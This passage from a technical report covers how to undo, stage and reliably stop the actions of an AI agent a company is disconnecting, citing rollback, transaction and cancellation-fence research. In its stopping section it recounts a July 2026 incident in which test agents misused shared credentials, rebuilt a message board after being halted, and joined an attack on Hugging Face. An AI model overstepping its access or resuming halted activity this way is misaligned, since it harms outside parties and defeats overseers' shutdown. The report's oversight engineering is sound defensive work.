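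A service's rules can make a list of channels obsolete on a fixed date. Google made its Workspace MCP servers generally available on November 24, 2026. According to Smith, Google's terms will require AI agents to reach Workspace through these servers starting February 1, 2027. An assistant that now uses Google's older programming interfaces will have to switch, which may change its channels, tools and logs.

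### What stops working without the assistant

By day 90, people at the invented company will have arranged their work around the assistant. The list should therefore include a line for each task that depends on the assistant, with a fallback and the longest interruption the company can tolerate. For the six o'clock job that updates the customer database, the fallback might be a salesperson reading the overnight mail, which takes 45 minutes. Somebody should try the fallback before the company connects the assistant, while the staff still remember how to do the work.

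Switching to another assistant may not be a dependable fallback. Smith reports that Google lets only approved partners use the Gmail server's tools for sending and replying to email, and hasn't explained who qualifies. Anthropic's connector already offers these functions. A small developer's replacement might only be able to leave drafts, even with the user's full consent. According to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*, business customers and developers complained that the new controls could complicate building agents.

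In February 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, during a dispute over limits on its military use, but the order gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court, so the case is better evidence of how long officials expected removing an AI supplier to take than of how a removal goes in practice.

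Two EU laws require parts of this planning. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must provide for a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running. These exit requirements would probably apply to a bank that uses an assistant to process loan applications, but not to one that uses it to tidy up meeting notes.

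Since September 2025, the Data Act has required providers of cloud and similar data-processing services to help customers in the EU switch to another provider or to their own systems. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice period to two months and the transition that follows to 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, after which the provider must erase it. From January 12, 2027, providers can no longer charge for switching. An assistant sold as a cloud service may well be covered, depending on how the supplier provides it.

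If the invented company isn't a financial firm, DORA places no direct duty on it. The Data Act could help it get its chats and uploaded files back from the assistant's supplier. But the 400 altered records are in the customer database, which a different supplier runs, and neither law required anyone to keep the old values.

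## Making changes that can be undone

Restoring a copy of the starting state can't undo every change. For example, it can't unsend an email. What the invented company can restore on day 90 therefore depends partly on how the assistant made each change, so the company has to decide how the assistant will make changes before giving it write access to anything.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify an agent's actions by their effect on the world state, which is everything outside the agent's own working text. (The working text is easy to roll back, because software can cut it off at an earlier point.) Write exec(*a*) for the effect of carrying out action *a*, id for no effect at all, and ∘ for doing the action on the right first and then the one on the left. The classes are then:

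| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | *a* leaves the world state as it was | Reading a file |
| Exactly reversible | An inverse *a*⁻¹ exists, with exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id | Creating a file, which deleting it reverses |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action comp(*a*) leaves an acceptable state | Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee |
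| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent" and define it by the condition exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), which means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That condition is too loose, because setting a customer's status to "closed" meets it but still changes the record. "No change" is the better name, although it covers only the service that the assistant reads from. Indexing 12,000 files alters none of them but leaves the company with a large copy to delete.

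The boundary between compensable and irreversible actions is a matter of judgement. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) counts it as irreversible because the sender cannot unsend it. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a salary list sent to the wrong person, so software that assigns one class to the whole email tool has to treat every email as irreversible.

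The minimum effort or expense needed to correct a wrong action depends on the action's class. It is zero for the first class, usually small for the second, and always more than zero for a compensable action. An irreversible action can't be corrected at all. Zhai and colleagues prove this, though it follows almost immediately from the definitions. The result is useful in practice because it directs attention to the tools, since even a better model can't unsend an email. Zhai and colleagues suggest giving services a way to compensate, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until late in a task.

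They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (tools in the first two classes) / (all tools available)

If the assistant has 12 tools, of which 5 only read, 4 are exactly reversible, 2 are compensable and 1 is irreversible, then ρ = 9/12 = 0.75. Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least 1 − ρ of the agent's actions, here a quarter, will carry an unavoidable cost. But that holds only if the agent uses its riskier tools at least as often as the others. Suppose the assistant made 5,000 reads, made 400 edits with the old values saved, and sent 25 emails. Only the emails, about 0.5% of the total, are hard to undo. The ratio is a quick way to compare two sets of tools, but it doesn't predict how much damage an agent will do.

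### The receiving system determines the class

A tool's name doesn't show how reversible its action is. "Delete file" is exactly reversible only while the file service's recycle bin keeps the file. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this bounded reversibility in *POLAR*. Before the agent takes a proposed action, their software looks for a way to undo it. If that way depends on a condition, the software counts it only if the condition holds at that moment.

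A deletion that is reversible at first may not stay reversible. Suppose the invented company's file service permanently removes files after 30 days in the bin. A file that the assistant deleted on day 12 is recoverable until day 42. When the company disconnects the assistant on day 90, it can recover only the files deleted in the last 30 days, even though every deletion passed a reversibility check at the time. If an employee empties the bin, the files in it are lost sooner. So the company's record of each deletion needs to include the last date the file can be recovered, and someone has to copy any important file by then.

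An edit to a customer record can be undone only if the old value still exists somewhere. Even then, the tools the assistant can call may be unable to restore the record, and a person may have to do it from the database's administrator page.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface that labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible and describes recovery using operations the application supports. Before a rollback, it lists the effects it can't compensate automatically. In a study with 37 participants, people reported feeling more control over recovery with TaskVM than with a conversational interface, a feeling that can be dangerous if the labels are wrong. Execution outcomes were the same in both conditions, so the study doesn't show that TaskVM helped people recover more.

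Agent software rarely offers a way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a state to which a system can return. It suits changes inside a system that the company controls, and what it captures depends on the part of the system that it copies:

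| Snapshot of | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Their contents, and which files exist | What running programs hold in memory |
| A database | Every record at one moment | Files, and anything the database has already sent elsewhere |
| A running process | Its memory and its place in the task | The files it was using, unless something saves them at the same moment |

If a rollback restores only the files, an agent that is still running will have file contents in its memory that are no longer on the disk. Restoring only the agent causes the opposite mismatch, because its memory will then hold older versions of the files than the disk does.

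*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that two existing sandbox systems took 0.84 and 1.07 seconds to save a snapshot of memory and files during coding tasks. That is slow for an agent exploring several solutions, which may need a snapshot after nearly every step. A typical step changed only about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of its files, so the DeltaBox system saves only the changes.

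For files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and adds an empty layer on top for new ones. To roll back, it switches to an older stack of layers, which takes the same time however far back it goes. For memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the process and starts a fresh copy from it when needed. It saves both while the agent is idle, so that they match. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, which overlapped with the wait for the model's next response. Rolling back took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 when DeltaBox had already discarded the duplicate and had to rebuild the process from a stored image.

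At that speed, delay is no longer a good reason to skip a snapshot, at least for agents that work in a sandbox. There is also evidence that snapshots help agents do their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its task. The software saves the agent's working text and workspace files before each model decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the text and files from that point and adds the note.

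On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% without rollback to 87.8% with it. When the agent instead restarted from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts, the rate was 78.0%. When Zhuang and colleagues rolled back the agent's text but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without rollback. The abandoned attempt's changes were still on the disk, and the agent no longer had the text that explained them.

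One of these tasks shows the benefit of restoring files exactly. The agent had to catalogue a set of astronomical images and leave six deliberately broken files unchanged. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 mini overwrote the six with valid images and later made new broken files that produced the expected errors but didn't match the originals. With rewinding, it returned to the point before the mistake and recovered the original files.

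Rewinding would probably work less well for office tasks than these results suggest. In the main benchmark, the agent received feedback from a checking program on which requirement it had failed, and office assistants don't get such reliable feedback. AgentRewind also does not restore some things, including files containing secrets, certain file permissions and the version history in the workspace's top folder.

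Neither DeltaBox nor AgentRewind can undo an agent's effects on external systems. DeltaBox can restore the agent to the moment before it updated a customer database, but the database will keep the update. Worse, an agent restored to a point before it sent an email may send the email again. AgentRewind doesn't repeat tool calls made before the chosen point, because it reads their results from a log. But it can't recall an email sent after that point, and the agent's note may not mention the email.

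### Staged changes

Delaying an email or a payment is safer than relying on undoing it. The software can stage the change, which means preparing it but holding it back until someone approves it or the task commits. The "undo send" button in many mail programs works this way. The program waits a few seconds before sending, and clicking the button stops the email from going out.

With an agent, the process goes roughly like this:

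1. The agent calls the tool for sending email.
2. Software between the agent and the tool puts the message in an outbox and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. The agent continues with the rest of the task.
4. When the task is complete, the software or a person checks all of it together.
5. The software sends the message if the task passes and deletes it if the task fails.

The check in step 4 covers the whole task because each call can look harmless on its own. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and drafts a message for the team's chat. The agent needs to read the logs and is expected to message the team, but its summary may include the key. Cordon records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the message back to the logs. It makes file changes in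 a separate working copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the task.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. With no protection, all 45 produced an effect that broke the rules. The team's own versions of existing defences, not the products themselves, stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. It could still fail on workflows the team didn't test.

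Staging is harder when the assistant needs a response. If it must ask a customer for a delivery date and then update the order, it can't hold the question until the order is finished. The company has to divide the task in two and accept that the first half becomes final earlier. A held message can also go out of date. A quotation written on Friday may contain an old price by the time somebody releases it on Monday. Messages left in the outbox could also still go out after the company disconnects the assistant, so it has to empty the outbox at the same time.

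### Compensation and sagas

Some actions have to take effect immediately. A hotel won't hold a room for a reservation that is still waiting in an agent's outbox. Compensation offsets an earlier action with a new one, such as cancelling the reservation.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the standard method in *Sagas* (1987). They wanted to run long database tasks without locking the data until the end. Their solution was to divide a task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*, each of which becomes final when it finishes, and to give each step a compensating step *C*₁, *C*₂, and so on. If the task fails after step *j*, the system runs:

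*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the invented company's assistant adds a new customer, issues an invoice to that customer and then fails to book a delivery. It should void the invoice before removing the customer. In the opposite order, the invoice would refer to a customer who no longer existed, and many databases would block the deletion. When some steps run in parallel, the system can compensate any two unrelated steps in either order.

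Undoing the steps of a saga doesn't remove every trace of them. The customer may have opened the invoice before the assistant voided it, and a refunded charge still appears on a bank statement.

It helps to write the steps for undoing or offsetting a change before the agent makes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an agent to change an outside system should also name and authorize a compensating action. Otherwise, someone has to invent one after a failure, possibly with help from the agent that caused it. *Always-On Agents* adds that each outside effect should stay linked to the record that justified it. If the company later finds that an email contained false instructions, it can list the bookings and payments that resulted from that email.

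Compensation also requires access to the hotel's booking system. The assistant can't cancel a reservation with a token that the company has already revoked, so somebody at the company needs separate access. Compensations may also fail or conflict with later edits, so a snapshot, where possible, gives a stronger guarantee than a saga.

### How Atomix combines staging and compensation

Most real tasks mix actions of several classes, and Atomix handles each class differently. It groups tool calls that should succeed or fail together into a transaction, and an orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, determines which calls belong together. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of software that intercepts the agent's calls, labels their effects and supplies a compensation if there is one.

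| Effect class | When the tool runs | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, including at a cost | Immediately | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a local file write | At commit | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | At commit | Atomix lets the call go ahead | Atomix discards it |

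While a transaction is open, Atomix records everything the transaction reads and every effect it may have. Once all its calls have returned or been cancelled by the orchestrator, the orchestrator seals the transaction so that nobody can add to it. If a late addition arrives, Atomix aborts. Without the seal, Atomix might release an email before recording another step in the same transaction.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Every read and effect has an epoch, a number that gives its place in a single order of events. Let *e*(*T*) be the highest epoch in transaction *T*, and *R*(*T*) the set of resources that *T* read or might change. For each resource *r*, the orchestrator keeps a number called frontier(*r*). It may raise this number to *e* only after every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touches *r* has committed or aborted. The commit rule is:

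frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

Transaction *T* can become final once all earlier work on the same resources has finished. Transactions on other resources don't delay it, and it never waits for itself, because the frontier depends only on transactions with lower epochs.

Even after the wait, the earlier work may have changed something that *T* relied on, so Atomix also checks whether anything *T* read has changed since. If so, it aborts *T* and tries again. Finally, the company can add its own check, such as a rule that no email may go to more than 50 people.

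### The travel booking, step by step

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The three reservations are reversible, though cancelling the hotel incurs a fee, and the email is irreversible.

Suppose the agent reserves the hotel and then the car, and both providers return real confirmations. The airline is slow, so the agent moves on and writes the confirmation email, which Atomix holds and reports to the agent as queued. Then the airline reports that the flight is full. Atomix aborts the transaction, cancels the car and the hotel, and deletes the email. The traveller never receives the confirmation, but somebody still owes the hotel its fee. Atomix marks the fee as unresolved so that a person can see that the abort didn't undo everything.

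Now suppose the flight succeeds and the orchestrator seals the transaction, with *e*(*T*) = 7. A second agent, working at epoch 5, is still editing the traveller's trip record, which the first agent read to find the dates. The orchestrator can't raise the trip record's frontier above 5 until the second agent finishes. Since 5 is less than 7, the booking can't commit and the email stays in the queue. When the second agent finishes, the frontier rises to 7 and the rule allows the booking to commit. But if the second agent moved the trip by a week, the reservations are for the wrong dates, so Atomix cancels all three and starts again with the new dates.

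An ordinary saga would cancel the reservations just as well. However, it would have sent the email as soon as the agent wrote it.

### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without duplicates or leftovers. When 30% of calls failed, Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 tasks (57%). Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and repeats the work from there, succeeded in 16 (53%). Six other methods, including a saga, succeeded in 0% to 7%.

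That last comparison is a statistical tie. It remained one in a larger test with a 10% failure rate, where Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay in 61. The other figures are also rough because the samples are small. For example, Atomix succeeded more often with 10% of calls failing (73%) than with none failing (60% of only ten tasks), although failures presumably don't improve its performance. On a separate set of web tasks with a 30% failure rate, Atomix succeeded 57% of the time and an alternative based on locks and logs succeeded 48% of the time, so the wide gap on the shop tasks is partly due to the choice of task.

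The case for Atomix over checkpoint replay comes from the email tests. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 workflows that aborted after the agent had tried to send an email:

| Method | Emails released from the 500 aborted workflows |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of workflows that succeeded, so Atomix didn't reach zero releases by blocking everything. Two other methods also released none, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

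In this test, an email counts as "invalid" if it came from a workflow that aborted. Atomix doesn't check whether a message is true or sensible, so if the assistant finishes its task but quotes the wrong price, Atomix will send the email. In a separate test with 22 invalid changes, Atomix committed all of them until Mohammadi and colleagues added a check written to catch them, and then it committed none.

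### What Atomix assumes

The guarantee depends above all on every tool call passing through an adapter. If the invented company's assistant clicks Send in one of the two signed-in browsers, no adapter holds the message, so Atomix has no record of it and can't undo it.

The adapters also have to be correct. When Mohammadi and colleagues labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix released 300 of the 500 emails. In another test, they made an adapter list too few of the resources that a call might touch, and 66 of 200 runs broke a rule about conflicting changes. Listing too many is safer, because it only makes transactions wait for each other unnecessarily. So somebody has to review the class of every tool, and do so again when a connector's developer changes what the tool does.

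The orchestrator must also raise the frontiers correctly. When it raised them too early, all 200 test transactions committed in the wrong order. The prototype runs as a single process on one machine, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim it would survive crashes across several machines.

Atomix still can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. Suppose one transaction contains all 25 of the invented company's customer emails. Atomix releases them one at a time. If the mail service fails permanently after the thirteenth, 13 customers have the message and 12 don't. Atomix reports which emails went out, but ordinary mail servers have no mechanism for sending either all the messages or none.

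### Cordon and STRATUS compared

Cordon and Atomix both hold outgoing actions but check for different problems. Atomix checks whether a transaction failed or conflicts with earlier work, while Cordon checks where the information in an action came from and whether the agent had authority to use it. In the outage example, Atomix would send the message containing the secret key unless somebody had written a check for it. A company could reasonably want both.

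*STRATUS*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applies rollback to agents that repair cloud services. The system keeps a stack of its actions during an attempted repair and measures how severe the fault is. If the repair makes matters worse, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the most recent, and the system tries another repair. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence for techniques like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

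Under the standard in STRATUS, the service should be no worse than before. That makes sense for an outage, where the service was already broken. It is too weak for customer records, because a database can run normally with 400 wrong addresses in it.

### Choosing a technique for each action

The invented company doesn't have to build Atomix to use these ideas. It can go through the assistant's tools one by one, assign a class to each action and choose the simplest technique that fits:

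| Action | Class | Technique | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or index a file | No change to the file | Log the read, so that someone can find the copy later | No |
| Edit one customer record | Exactly reversible if someone saved the old value | Save the old value automatically before the edit | No |
| Edit many records at once | The same, but mistakes are larger | Database snapshot as well as the old values | Once for the batch |
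| Move or label an email | Exactly reversible | Log the old folder and labels | No |
| Delete a file | Exactly reversible until the bin empties | Send it to the bin, and block permanent deletion | No |
| Invite someone to a meeting | Compensable | Store the event's identifier, so that someone can cancel it | Only for people outside the company |
| Email a customer | Irreversible in the worst case | Hold it in an outbox or as a draft | Yes |
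| Share a file outside the company | Permission is reversible, but disclosure isn't | Hold the change until someone approves it | Yes |
| Create a webhook or scheduled job | Exactly reversible, except for what it does in the meantime | Record its identifier and add it to the channel list | Yes |
| Change anything through a browser | Unknown until someone sees the page | Use an ordinary tool instead where one exists | Yes |

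Webhooks and scheduled jobs are easy to delete, but they need approval because each one is a new channel that can trigger actions long after the conversation in which it was created.

Whether approval is worthwhile for other actions depends on what undo leaves unprotected. Take the earlier formula for expected loss, with error chance *p*, loss *L*, undo success chance *q* and undo cost *c*. Let *h* be the chance that a reviewer notices an error, and *a* the cost of the review. Approval pays for itself when:

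*ph*[(1 − *q*)*L* + *qc*] > *a*

Suppose that 1% of actions contain errors, a reviewer notices 70% of them, and each review takes a minute and costs $1. A wrong email to a customer costs $2,000 and can't be undone, so a review saves $14 on average. A wrong address in one record costs $200, but an undo works 95% of the time and costs $5, so a review saves only about 10 cents, less than it costs. The bulk edit in the earlier example could cause a $50,000 loss and has a 90% chance of being undone successfully. Reviewing it saves about $38, which justifies more than half an hour of a reviewer's time.

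Reviewing the 25 emails would take less than half an hour over 90 days. Reviewing all 400 edits one at a time would take almost seven hours, and *h* would probably fall as the reviewer got bored.

Blocking too much also makes agents less useful. Kang and colleagues had their software block any change that it couldn't reverse well enough, and this improved average results in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Several of the stronger models did much worse on shop tasks, where customers often want changes that nobody can fully reverse. Zhuang and colleagues tried an automatic reviewer that could reject any action it classified as unsafe, and the success rate of GPT-5.4 fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. Neither test involved human reviewers. People can more easily tell a legitimate request from a mistake, but they also reject good actions they don't understand.

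An approval should apply to one specific action. POLAR has an option to ask the user for confirmation, but it first searches recent messages for a word of consent, so a "yes" to an earlier question might count as approval. The invented company's approval screen should show the exact text, the recipients, any attachments, and whether anyone can undo the action and, if so, until when. If the assistant changes the message after a person approves it, the software should ask again.

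## Stopping work in progress

On day 90, the invented company begins to disconnect its assistant. It has to stop the assistant's tasks first, because a running task can change records while somebody is restoring them. Pressing Stop usually ends the part of a task the user can see. Other services may already have the rest and can finish it without the assistant.

Suppose that a salesperson asked the assistant to arrange a delivery and pressed Stop halfway through. The task could have left all of this behind:

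| Left behind | What can happen after Stop |
|---|---|
| An email in the mail service's queue | The service sends it |
| A subtask passed to the courier's own agent | The courier's agent books a van |
| A timer set for tomorrow morning | It starts a new run, which messages the customer |
| A failed database update waiting to retry | The retry succeeds and changes the record |
| A warehouse slot on hold until five o'clock | The warehouse confirms the slot and charges for it |

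The company can ask each service to cancel, but a reply of "cancelled" is weak evidence that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation is only a request in both MCP and A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other. The receiving service only has to try to stop the work, which may still finish. *Agentao* (2026) describes agent software that passes a cancellation only to tools that support one, but records an ending for every cancelled call so that somebody can later see which calls were interrupted.

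*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that go into the program that runs a model's tools, and checks Joshi's own desktop program against them. Joshi's program passed a test that no new tool or request starts after a stop, but it failed the overall checklist item on stopping. One listed problem is a command that starts early, from a reply that the program then discards. The command can keep running under an identifier that the model never received.

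Stopping one agent can also leave others acting on its output. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, put a faulty output into teams of agents and tried the stop controls in A2A. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all further changes based on its output in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent worked in all 42 but lost all the unfinished, unaffected work. Emptying the queues would not have been enough. In tests on their own software, only 1 of 76 preventable changes was already waiting when the alarm went off, and agents that had not yet run would have made the rest. Airlock traces which agents read the faulty output and stops those. A company removing its only assistant can cancel everything, but one removing a single agent from a team needs a record of which agents read its output.

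New agents may also resume what the old ones were doing. Zhan and colleagues recount an incident from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used shared credentials to turn a package repository into a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

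### The race between a stop and a change

Suppose the assistant sends a new address to the customer database at ten o'clock. The salesperson presses Stop a fifth of a second later, and the screen shows "Stopped" almost at once. The database still saves the new address half a second after ten, because the stop went to a different program.

The tool has to check for a cancellation and make the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, even if it checks just before the change, a stop may arrive between the two. Airlock prevents this with a lock that only one operation can hold at a time, and both stop commands and changes need it. If the stop gets the lock first, Airlock blocks the change. If the change gets it first, the change goes ahead and the log records that it preceded the stop.

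This is an example of a fence, a check at the point where a change takes effect that rejects work authorized before a cut-off. A fence still has to be in place in time. Airlock counts on a stop command only if:

*t* + *b* + *s* < *d*

Here *t* is the present time, *b* is the time allowed for working out what to stop, *s* is the time the command needs to take effect, and *d* is the earliest moment the change could happen. By default *b* is 50 milliseconds and *s* is 400, so the change has to be more than 450 milliseconds away. Even that can be too short, because at the busiest site in the tests the slowest 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer.

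When Zhan and colleagues added four seconds of delay, a version of Airlock that ignored these deadlines let a change through in 1 of 12 runs, while the normal version let none through. A person pressing Stop has no calculated deadline to rely on, so they should assume that any change due within the next few seconds will happen.

### Cancellation, timeout and resume in six frameworks

Most developers build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the steps and supplies the stop controls. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks. The tests involved no AI model. Each was a tiny scripted workflow with a tool that added a line to a log, so Khan could see exactly when a change happened and how many times. Khan fixed the definition of a failure before running each test:

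- **Cancellation:** Khan cancelled a run while its tool was working. The framework failed if it reported the cancellation and the change happened afterwards.
- **Timeout:** A deadline passed while the tool was working. The framework failed if it reported the timeout and the change happened afterwards.
- **Resume:** A run made a change, paused and then resumed. The framework failed if the change happened twice.

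| Framework | Cancellation | Timeout | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Failed with blocking tools | Failed | Failed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed with blocking tools | Passed | Passed |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed with blocking tools | Failed | Passed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed with blocking tools | Passed | Passed |
| CrewAI | Failed | Reported the timeout only after the change had happened | Not tested |
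| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

All six frameworks failed the cancellation test in some form. A blocking tool keeps control until it finishes, so the framework runs it on a separate thread to keep the program responsive. Cancelling the run stops the program from waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. Three of the Python frameworks (LangGraph, Microsoft's and OpenAI's) passed when the same tool was asynchronous, because an asynchronous tool regularly hands back control and can be interrupted when it does. JavaScript has no equivalent way to interrupt an asynchronous tool, and LangGraph.js failed with both kinds. A user who presses Stop can't tell which kind is running.

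LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had timeout failures, but neither had its own time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. OpenAI's SDK avoids the problem partly by not allowing a time limit on a blocking tool, which is inconvenient for developers but accurately reflects what the software can stop.

Both versions of LangGraph failed the resume test because they restart a paused step from the beginning, repeating anything the step did before the pause. If the invented company pauses its tasks on Friday and resumes them on Monday, a customer could receive the same email twice.

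Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that developers often recommend for these problems. Temporal passed the resume test. But a blocking tool still made its change after a cancellation unless it regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports. Tools also made changes after a timeout. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so a developer who reads it can design around them.

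These tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of failed stop controls. Six were about work repeated after a resume, and two were about cancelled runs that kept going, one in LangGraph and one in LlamaIndex. Several of the frameworks have released newer versions since July 2026, so a company should rerun the tests, which need no model or paid account, on the version it uses.

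### A fence outside the framework

Since the framework's own controls fail, Khan put the fence outside it. SoundGate is a small separate program that must approve each change before a tool makes it. For stopping and resuming, it works like this:

1. A wrapper around the tool sends SoundGate the identifier of the run and a key that names the change, such as "refund for order 1041".
2. If somebody has cancelled the run, SoundGate refuses.
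3. If SoundGate has already released a change with the same run and key, it refuses the duplicate.
4. Otherwise it releases the change, and the wrapper lets the tool make it.

A leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but step 2 rejects its change. With SoundGate in place, late changes from cancelled runs no longer took effect in any of the six frameworks, and the two versions of LangGraph no longer repeated changes after a resume. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript. After Khan killed SoundGate mid-run and restarted it, it still rejected changes from cancelled runs and duplicate changes.

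SoundGate doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. In 20 simulated customer-service conversations, it released all 20 legitimate changes the agent attempted, adding about a millisecond to each.

SoundGate can recognize a retry as a duplicate only if the tool reuses the same key. It also can't recall a change it has already released, such as a payment request that is waiting for the bank's reply. Its most important weakness, which Atomix shares, is that a tool without the wrapper bypasses it altogether. Khan's remedy is to confine the tools to a network where they can reach only SoundGate, so that a forgotten wrapper causes an obvious error instead of an unnoticed change. Changes a tool makes without the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need further restrictions.

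The invented company buys its assistant from a supplier and can't add wrappers to the supplier's code. If the company runs the MCP server for its customer database, it can put a fence in that server. For mail sent through the supplier's own connector, the company depends on what the supplier and the mail service provide.

### Root-scoped quiescence

A fence around one database doesn't show that the whole assistant has stopped. Zhu and Wang address this with what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original permission behind a set of tasks, tokens and sub-agents. It is quiescent when nothing that depends on it can cause a new change at any of the services on an agreed list. The procedure has four steps:

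1. **Retire the authority.** A permanent record marks the current version of the permission as ended. From then on, nobody can use it to issue a token or start a subtask. The same record fixes the list of services to check and of messages already on their way between them.
2. **Fence each service.** Every service starts refusing changes that rely on the retired version. This can't happen everywhere at the same instant, so a service may accept a change after step 1 but before its own fence is up. It must then issue a receipt for that change.
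3. **Account for everything in transit.** Each message on the list must end in one of three ways: a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
4. **Return a verdict.** The checker combines the evidence from all the services.

Step 3 is necessary because every service can accurately report an empty queue while work is still under way. Suppose the assistant's task service reports that it has nothing waiting to go out, then sends a booking to the courier, and the courier reports an empty inbox just before the booking arrives. Both reports are accurate, but the courier will still send a van. Matching individual messages catches this, but comparing totals might not, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

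| Verdict | What the evidence shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is up and the checker has accounted for every task and message | Continue with the disconnection |
| Not quiescent | Something that depends on the old permission is still live, or a change got past a fence | Close it, or investigate the change |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, but there is no proof of live work | Get the evidence or isolate the service |

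If one service has live work and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the known problem takes priority. Waiting never turns an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one. Airlock uses a similar set of three outcomes, and an overload test shows why the third is needed. In a workflow of 63 agents, records reached the central controller up to 91 seconds late, and Airlock did not declare the fault contained in any of 22 runs. This was correct, because harmful changes had got through in 21 of them.

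A quiescent verdict doesn't mean that the task is complete, that every program is idle or that anyone has reversed the earlier changes.

### A worker shared by two owners

Zhu and Wang illustrate the procedure with a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for two owners. In this report's example, the owners are the invented company's sales and support teams. The company wants to end the sales team's permission, *A*, and keep the support team's, *B*.

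Under *A*, a message telling the worker to confirm a delivery is already in its queue, and the courier is holding a van. The IT manager cancels the sales task and receives an acknowledgement, then revokes the sales team's token and sees the program on the company's own computer exit. The cancellation, revocation and exit are all real, but the worker can still read the message and book the van.

Deleting the worker would prevent that, but it would also end the support team's jobs. Leaving it alone would let old sales jobs continue on the strength of access that now belongs to support. The procedure separates the two:

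- The company retires *A*, and the courier and the queue put up their fences.
- If the courier accepted the booking before its fence went up, it issues a receipt, and the company knows that it has a van to cancel. If the booking arrives later, the courier refuses it.
- The support team's own jobs continue under *B*.
- A job that started under *A* may continue if *B* alone would be enough to authorize it. The system has to make a fresh decision under *B*, for exactly the same operation, and keep a receipt.
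- A job that needs both permissions can't continue under *B*, so it has to finish or stop before the company can get a quiescent verdict.

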